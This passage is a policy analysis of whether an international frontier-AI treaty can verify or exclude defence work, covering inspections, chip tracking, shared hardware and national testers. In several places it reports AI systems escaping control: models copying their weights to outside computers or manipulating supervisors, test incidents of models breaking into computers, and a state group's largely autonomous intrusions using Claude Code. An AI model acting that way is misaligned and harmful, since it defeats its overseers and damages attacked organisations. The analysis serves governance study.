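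A treaty signed soon would therefore have to begin with inspectors, cameras, seals and interviews. Negotiators could require new devices to replace some visits as soon as an agreed panel had tested them. That order could suit ministries badly, because the methods available first also bring the most foreigners into their buildings.

### An inspection of Project A

Suppose a treaty requires parties to declare their AI chips, bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires tests on every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty does not exempt defence, but a defence ministry may keep its missions secret. The example assumes that power meters and a small computer trusted by both sides already work, although the reports did not find all of this ready.

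1. **Declaration.** The ministry reports 100,000 chips. It gives the location to cleared secretariat staff, who count the chips, seal the racks and install meters on the power supply. Other governments learn only the number.
2. **Training.** The base run takes 145 days and the fine-tuning 35 hours, for a total of 5.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each week the ministry sends the secretariat a fingerprint of its training log and of the current weights.
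3. **Testing.** Cleared national testers run the agreed tests. They certify that the model passed and attach the fingerprint of the weights they tested. The detailed scores stay in the ministry.
4. **Challenge.** A year after training began, a rival government presents satellite pictures of a data centre that it believes belongs to the ministry. The cooling plant has run at full power since the reported training ended. The rival suspects a second, unreported run and requests an inspection.
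5. **Access.** The ministry switches off screens, covers signs and closes the planning offices. The inspectors choose 500 chip positions at random and find a chip with the right serial number in each. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips had been missing, this check would have found at least one gap with a probability of more than 99%.
6. **Opening the record.** The inspectors choose several short periods of the training run at random. The ministry opens the logs for those periods inside the trusted computer, which repeats the calculations and compares the results with the saved weights. The inspectors see only whether they match.

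The inspectors then have to account for the whole year. At the assumed speed, the chips could have performed about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The reported training used 5.05 × 10²⁶ of this. If the records and meter readings confirm that running the finished model for the ministry's staff used another 6.15 × 10²⁶, then about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equal to 40 days of full use, remains unexplained.

| Question | Finding |
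|---|---|
| Are the declared chips in place? | Yes |
| Did the reported run stay below 10²⁷ FLOP? | Yes |
| Did the testers examine the model that this run produced? | Yes |
| Could the chips have completed another run above 10²⁶ FLOP? | Yes, so the inspectors cannot rule one out |

The ministry might have an innocent explanation, such as idle chips that drew power or secret work that it had not logged properly. The treaty could give it a fixed time to supply more records and require closer metering the following year. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, so that other governments could respond without first proving what the ministry had done.

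Even a clean result could leave a large amount of computation undetected, because the estimate of total capacity assumes that the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. If they ran at 50%, they could have performed about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP more, three times the testing threshold. Baker and colleagues include better estimates of how efficiently a data centre can work in their list of research problems.

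The certificate also applies only to the weights that the testers saw. If the ministry fine-tuned the model again, the fingerprint would no longer match, and somebody would have to decide whether to test the new version. The ministry might do the fine-tuning on a smaller computer outside the inspection system. Baker and colleagues deal only with work on thousands of chips over several months, so their methods would probably miss it.

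Passing the tests would not show that the model was safe either, since a ministry could comply fully with a poor test. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, and warn that many important properties may be impossible to verify even if inspectors know they have the right model.

### Spying by inspectors

Ministries have good reason to fear that foreign inspectors might copy a model's weights. Even details of a chip layout or cooling system could help an intelligence service.

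States already take several precautions against espionage in nuclear inspections. American law, in a section titled *IAEA inspections and visits*, requires government staff to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. It also bars nationals of countries the United States designates as supporters of terrorism from inspecting. The President must have the counterintelligence risks assessed at least every five years. An AI treaty could add a rule that inspectors bring no electronics of their own and leave all equipment behind.

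Escorts offer less protection against a monitoring device, because they cannot see what happens inside it. The host would want to examine every component, but the inspecting state would worry that the host might alter it in the process. The two sides could choose devices at random from a common batch, install some and take others apart. They could also keep the device's output as small as possible, as the Trilateral Initiative did. A device that can send only a yes or a no each month would be of little use for stealing a model made up of many billions of numbers.

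### Undeclared sites

Careful inspection of a declared data centre reveals nothing about a hidden one. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

One recommendation is to track AI chips instead of searching for the buildings that house them. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so an international body could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is still where its owner declared it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose registers of factories, chips and data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them.

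A register works best for chips that have not yet been made. For those already sold, governments would have to rely on sales records, owners' declarations and inspections. A ministry that had bought chips in secret might not declare them. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could find some of these chips, and their task would be easier if the treaty made an undeclared data centre a breach in itself, because other governments would then only have to prove that the chips were there. If the treaty instead allowed undeclared military sites, as the American nuclear exclusion does, finding one would not prove a breach.

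### Hardware that one side built

A government cannot rely on a yes-or-no answer from a machine it distrusts. The host or the inspecting state might have influence over the company that designed a chip, and a hidden flaw could produce false reports or leak secrets.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to build trust. Rival states could design the security parts together and justify each choice to one another. Or each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would shut down if the two gave different results. The sides could also build the protective cases for each other's chips, which would give each an incentive to make the cases strong. In their example, duplicating parts raises the extra cost from 5% to 10%, which might be acceptable relative to the price of the AI chip.

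They would also take about one in every thousand finished devices for detailed examination. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, this sampling would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. That would discourage large-scale cheating with training runs, which needs many altered devices. It would do less to protect the weights because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief might need to compromise only one device. They therefore combine sampling with factory supervision and random distribution of the finished devices.

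All of this takes time, and a very suspicious government might insist on an entirely new design. Until both sides trusted the hardware, they could rely more on evidence that is harder to falsify in the same way, such as physical counts and separate power readings.

### A ministry that certifies itself

Using national testers avoids the risk of spying, but the testers may not be independent. Their careers depend on the government whose model they examine, and a minister who needs the model for a war may not want it to fail. Other governments would have reason to doubt the results, because tests of the M85 submunition were unreliable.

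The treaty could reduce this dependence without showing foreigners the model. The international secretariat could choose the tests and keep them secret until the day they are run. The treaty could require two teams from separate agencies to run them, and require states to make issuing a false certificate a crime under national law. Testers would also need a protected way to report pressure from their superiors. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as one of the simplest methods to introduce, though the programmes' success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are to the government.

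Another safeguard is to check the testers' work by machine. Some AI chips can run a program in a protected area where the model's owner and the program's author cannot see each other's material. In principle, the secretariat could supply a sealed test, the ministry could supply the model, and the chip could issue a signed pass or fail result. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. For now, a certificate from national testers would show that named officials vouched for the test. Other governments would have to decide how far to trust it, given that those officials could go to prison for revealing a failed test.

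## Whether a frontier AI treaty can exclude defence work

Inspectors could check much of a defence ministry's AI work without learning its secrets, but only if its government joins a treaty that covers that work. If that government refuses, the others can exclude defence work so that it will join, or go ahead without it. Which choice reduces risk more depends on the kind of harm they fear and how much work would end up under the exclusion.

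### Why an exclusion could defeat the treaty

A model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whether a company or an army trained it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, use this reasoning in their complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that a breakout to superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They therefore call for coordination "encompassing all relevant companies and governments", and they list secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the ways their agreement could fail.

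*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes to a similar view from a national perspective. The report examines how the US government might run its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. It warns that powerful, uncontrolled AI could endanger humanity "regardless of whether it is built in the US or elsewhere". A capable model might copy its weights to outside computers or manipulate its supervisors before its training was complete. A treaty that covered only models on sale to the public would not address this risk.

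The exclusion might also exempt the most capable models, which most need testing, if a government moved its best researchers and most of its chips into a defence project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a US administration might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency production law, to claim so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether that would work. If it did, a treaty limited to civilian work would cover little frontier AI development in the United States.

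Companies and ministries could also relabel civilian work as defence work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that civilian and military AI are so alike that "states can easily disguise military AI developments behind civilian activities". They have in mind a treaty that limits military AI. Under a treaty that exempts it, governments would instead gain by presenting civilian work as military, and outsiders would find that just as hard to detect.

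Secrecy about military models is also risky. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger before AGI arrives is uncertainty about what rivals can do, because it leads governments to miscalculate. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack a rival's data centres because it wrongly feared a breakthrough. Miles Brundage disagrees with Kreps and attributes instability to the speed of competition, which pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. A military AI race exempt from the treaty could be both secret and fast, so it would raise the concerns of all three.

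These arguments deserve more weight if losing control of a model is likely, but nobody can measure that likelihood. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at all tasks. The survey records opinion, but the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside computers during tests make that opinion harder to dismiss. A government that mainly fears fraud or faulty medical software has less reason to insist that a treaty cover defence ministries.

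### Why governments might insist on an exclusion

Several writers support parts of the case for a civilian-only treaty, though none of those cited below proposes one. Governments would probably stress the argument that the major powers will not accept anything wider. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which governments are very unlikely to grant given the security and economic interests involved. Scher and colleagues want to cover military work but concede that the most powerful states will join only if the agreement is "in line with their national security and economic interests". Unlike the landmine treaty, an AI treaty could achieve little without the largest powers.

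An exclusion for defence might not satisfy a treaty's strongest opponents. McBride and Thierer think it would be "foolish" for the United States to accept formally binding constraints on its AI industry, most of which is civilian. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero", but give no calculation. They disclose in a footnote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the middle section, which includes this estimate, and that they edited it. An exclusion is more likely to win over officials who accept rules for companies but not for their own laboratories. The United States and Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on roughly those terms but have not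 ratified it.

A civilian treaty could also reduce a good deal of harm by itself. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence between great powers. He is more worried that it would help individuals and small groups obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Such people would normally use a model they could buy or download, which a civilian treaty would cover. They could get a ministry's classified model only if somebody stole or leaked it.

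Some state misuse of AI depends on commercial models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about thirty companies and government bodies. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the tool did 80 to 90% of the work by itself, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. If a civilian treaty had required safeguards in Claude Code, they would have applied to this group too, but they would not apply to a group with its own model.

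Supporters of an exclusion can also argue that governments could widen the treaty later. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their own agreement, starting with joint declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. They also mention the precedent of the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons.

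The same history shows how slowly this can happen. The 1974 cap took eleven years, and the comprehensive ban of 1996 is still not in force. Scher and colleagues also note that parties have never formally amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. Delay creates a further problem for AI, because once a dangerous model exists, rules on training are no longer enough and governments have to control how people run it. A later treaty could limit a ministry's future training runs, but it would be much harder to make the ministry delete a model it already had.

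### What the public evidence shows about state projects

The case against excluding defence work would be stronger if governments were known to be training frontier models in secret, but the firmest public evidence is of governments using models that companies trained. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, for instance, shows that defence money reaches frontier developers and that the armed forces rely on them.

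Some apparent state projects are commercial or only proposals. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, but the partners are OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. Dodge and Hochberg report that the companies' spending has lagged well behind the announcement. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes this recommendation but treats a government-run project as a scenario, and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is.

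The evidence for China is more indirect. The 2025 spying campaign shows that a group with state support could run an attack largely through AI, but the model was American. A Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, cited by Dodge and Hochberg, found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. This is evidence of demand for computing power, but it does not show that any of the eleven trained a frontier model or that the work was military.

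The remaining claims are conjecture. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today" but might appear as governments recognised what was at stake. They gave no evidence for this judgment, and it does not cover late 2026. Dodge and Hochberg assert that America's adversaries are already turning AI into a weapon, but identify no frontier model that a government trained for that purpose.

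A lack of public reports would also prove little, since governments hide such work. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 high-end chips are hard to conceal, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. Foreign governments would therefore probably know about Project A's data centre, since that hypothetical ministry model uses 100,000 chips, but might not publish what they knew.

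Negotiators can't assume that exempt defence projects are either trivial or more advanced than AI companies' projects. A treaty would also have to last through changes in government policy. If a state had no frontier project when it signed, a defence exclusion would still leave it free to start one later.

### What draft treaties do about military work

The MIRI draft binds governments directly and has no military exemption. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft's first article forbids signatories from developing superintelligence or allowing others within their jurisdiction to work towards it. The limits on compute apply to training by "the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes a defence ministry.

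| Type of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are far below today's frontier. The ministry in Project A would pass the 10²⁴ limit after about seven hours and use about 500 times that amount over the whole project, so the draft would ban the project. It would also ban the company's training run in Project B, in which banks and an intelligence agency use the same model, and the agency's fine-tuning run, which at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 50 times the limit for further training. Armed forces could still run existing models, since the draft restricts training and research much more than use.

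Scher and colleagues do make concessions on inspection. Article VII allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security, much like managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The commentary gives the example of armies and intelligence agencies that want no monitoring of their data centres. It says somebody must still verify that these sites do no dangerous AI work, but acknowledges that different rules for different sites might look unfair.

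The draft's voting rules could create a much larger gap. Its Executive Council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The draft council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own military sites. The two governments with the largest AI industries would then have something close to a self-judging exception from challenge inspections, even though the text exempts none of their work. Continuous monitoring of declared sites would reduce this problem, but challenge inspections exist mainly for undeclared ones.

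The draft also lets members take "Protective Actions" against a suspected project as a last resort. These include sabotage and military strikes, and a state may act without asking the council first. If China blocked an inspection of a military laboratory, the United States could claim a right to attack the laboratory. That might deter cheating, but it makes a disputed inspection much more dangerous than under the chemical weapons rules.

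The withdrawal clause uses the same "supreme interests" test as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a departing party must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips before leaving. On paper, this prevents a ministry from leaving with its data centre intact. A government leaving because it feared an attack would be the least likely to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They present the text as an illustration for experts to revise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that its authors are "not well-versed in international law".

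Other proposals handle state projects less directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on training runs above a certain amount of compute. Such a cap would apply to any run above the limit, whoever carried it out, so it would cover a defence ministry unless another clause excluded defence.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. According to the paper's announcement, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, parties would pause AI development once AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, found the risks unacceptable. If the institutes tested commercial models but had no access to a defence ministry's more capable one, that model could become unacceptably risky without triggering the pause. A defence exclusion would therefore weaken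 the treaty even if every civilian developer complied.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes giving one international body a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice. The proposal draws on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. A national defence project to build AGI would break the monopoly, so the plan could not exempt military development. It could, however, let each member decide how to use the resulting system, within any limits the members agreed.

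### Doubts about any such treaty

Dodge and Hochberg consider AI arms control a "category error". They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas the same AI model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in it. They also expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while American law would force American companies to comply. They think the West should instead deny its rivals chips and the machines that make them.

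Dodge and Hochberg's remedy weakens part of their objection. If governments can track chips closely enough to keep them from China, they also have some means of checking a limit on training. Scher and colleagues base their verification plan on the same narrow supply chain. They say that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. Both sides agree that chips are the point of control, but they disagree about whether rivals could ever share that control. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is stronger when they describe how smugglers and cloud services already get around export controls, because the same evasion would make a treaty harder to enforce.

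The fear of Chinese cheating also counts against a defence exclusion. A secret military training run would at least breach a full-scope treaty, but China and the United States could both carry one out legally under a treaty that covered only civilian work.

A related doubt is whether anyone inside a one-party state could challenge a ministry that wrongly labelled work as defence. The forum post *local detours on a narrow path* argues that *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about one-party states. In the United States, a court or a congressional committee might challenge the label, though both often defer to the executive on security. In China, the ruling party stands above the ministries, the courts and the companies, so other governments would have little reason to trust an internal check.

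In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that proposals drawn up in advance achieve much. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which governments signed only after Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. If he is right, the wording of a security clause matters less than its drafters hope. But the treaty also regulated military forces directly, and Scher and colleagues cite it because it made the great powers scrap dozens of warships. Governments have therefore accepted limits on their most valued weapons when they wanted to end a race.

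Vaynman and Volpe want a group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", to keep military and civilian AI distinguishable. Its members might require military systems to use separate hardware, verifiable watermarks or distinct safety protocols. This could make a defence exclusion easier to police, since developers could not claim the exemption for a training run without the agreed markers. The plan suits finished weapons better than general-purpose models. In Project B, the company's training run would need no military marker, because nothing about it is military until the agency receives its copy.

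### How much work would each treaty cover?

Suppose governments can choose between two treaties. The first covers civilian and military work, but several major powers refuse to join, so its members hold 40% of the world's frontier compute. The second excludes defence work and attracts states that hold 95% of that compute. Defence work uses 20% of the members' compute.

| | Full-scope treaty | Treaty that excludes defence |
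|---|---|---|
| Compute held by members | 40% | 95% |
| Exempt defence work | 0% | 19% (a fifth of 95%) |
| Compute covered | 40% | 76% |
| Compute not covered | 60% | 24% |

On this measure, excluding defence work nearly doubles the treaty's coverage. The exclusion would still be the better choice if fewer states joined, as long as members held more than 50% of frontier compute, because four fifths of 50% is 40%, which is the treaty's coverage without the exclusion.

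Members can reverse this result by relabelling other work as defence. The second treaty covers 76 percentage points of compute, 36 more than the first. If members relabelled 36 of those points, or about 47% of the covered work, the two treaties would cover the same amount, and any further relabelling would make the exclusion the worse choice. At the point where the treaties are equal, members would be calling about 58% of all their compute defence work. Other governments might notice this if they knew the totals, but they would not know them under an exclusion that requires no declarations.

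The share of frontier compute held by the states that join matters just as much and is harder to know. If a full-scope treaty could attract states with 80% of frontier compute, it would cover more than a treaty that excludes defence work, even if no state relabelled civilian work as defence. Governments that want an exclusion have an interest in insisting that they won't join without one, and other governments can't easily tell whether they mean it.

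### When one uncovered project is enough

Coverage is a reasonable measure of a treaty's value when harms add up. If faulty models cause accidents in hospitals and banks, a treaty that makes twice as many models safer should prevent roughly twice as many accidents. Coverage is a poor measure when one project could cause a disaster that affects everybody.

Suppose a dangerous project needs 5% of the world's frontier compute. The full-scope treaty leaves enough compute outside its rules for 12 such projects. The treaty that excludes defence leaves enough for four, three in members' defence ministries and one in a state that did not join. Assume that covered projects are safe and that each uncovered project independently has the same chance of causing a disaster.

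| Chance that each uncovered project causes a disaster | Chance of at least one disaster, full-scope treaty | Chance of at least one disaster, defence excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 34% |
| 50% | More than 99% | 94% |

With a 10% chance per project, the exclusion roughly halves the overall risk, but the remaining risk is still higher than any government would tolerate elsewhere. With a 50% chance, raising coverage from 40% to 76% barely reduces the risk. Only a treaty that covered almost every project would help, and Scher and colleagues believe the world is in this situation. A government that thinks the chance is closer to 1% per project would find the civilian treaty fairly attractive, since the overall risk would be about 4%.

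The risk would also grow over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level each year. If the world's total compute stayed the same, a dangerous project would need less than 2% of it after one year, and the compute outside the civilian treaty would be enough for 14 such projects. If each project had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from 34% to 77%, even though the treaty would still cover 76% of frontier compute.

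For the same reason, a small exemption can undo a strict limit. If the MIRI draft exempted only 1% of the chips in Project A (1,000 chips), the ministry could use them to reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 29 days.

### Four clauses compared

Negotiators have more choices than covering defence fully or leaving it out. The table compares four possible clauses for a treaty that requires developers to report and test large models. The ratings are judgments based on how similar clauses have worked in other treaties.

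| Clause | Project A: the ministry's own model | Project B: the company's model and the agency's copy | Acceptability to major military powers | Residual risk | Ease of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion of defence | No duties at any stage | The company must test its model. The agency's copy is exempt if intelligence counts as defence | High | High, because nobody outside the state need know what the ministry trains | Easy. A contract with the ministry can turn a civilian run into a defence run |
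| Self-judging exception | All duties apply until the government invokes the exception, which it could do at once | All duties apply, but the government could suspend some of the company's too | High | High if governments invoke it routinely | Easy, though others can allege bad faith if they learn of it |
| Notified derogation | The ministry reports its chips and cleared staff test the model. Location and purpose stay secret | The company's duties continue. The agency may use too few chips to need a notice | Medium, but low for projects whose existence is secret | Medium, depending on which duties continue | Moderate. A ministry could renew the derogation indefinitely |
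| Exclusion of uses, with safety duties kept on development | The ministry must report and test the model, but may use it as it likes | The company must test its model. The agency must too if the treaty counts its fine-tuning with the base run | Low to medium | Lowest of the four, though weak tests and hidden sites remain a problem | Hard by relabelling, but possible by concealment |

The first two clauses would probably attract the most members. They differ little in practice, because a defence ministry can always give a plausible security reason. The self-judging exception is clearly better only if governments must announce each use of it.

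For loss of control, the choice is between the last two options, a notified derogation and keeping safety duties on development. Both involve someone outside the project's management in testing, and neither regulates how an army fights. A government that mainly wants to keep inspectors away would find a notified derogation easier to accept. Keeping safety duties on development removes the incentive to relabel work as defence. Negotiators could also combine the two, so that a ministry may suspend foreign inspection after giving notice but may never suspend testing.

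Ministries are likely to object that any duty on development would bring outsiders into their laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse describes oversight that could take place inside one government. The report proposes that a state-run AGI project have emergency procedures for pausing, a channel through which technical staff can dissent, and a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe separately from the people managing the risk. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. Staff would report on the model's abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever it showed an ability listed as dangerous. A treaty could require every party to adopt such rules without requiring any of them to share the results with foreigners.

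In Project A, a rule that required reports at 10²⁶ FLOP and at every subsequent doubling would produce reports after about 29, 58 and 116 days of the 145-day run. The ministry's leaders would have three chances to stop before the model was complete. Other governments would still need evidence that somebody had written the reports and that the board could refuse approval. If the President could dismiss the board's members, they might approve whatever he wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse based the proposals on interviews with experts, since no such project has tested them.

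If the major powers rejected even these duties, the others would have to decide whether a civilian treaty was worth signing. They could reduce the risk by asking each party in return to report only the total number of AI chips it exempts as defence work. That would reveal less than an inspection, but it would show whether parties had begun relabelling civilian chips as military ones. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years. A civilian treaty could provide that the exclusion lapses at the first such conference unless the parties vote to renew it. Governments that wanted to keep military work outside the treaty would then have to persuade the others again.
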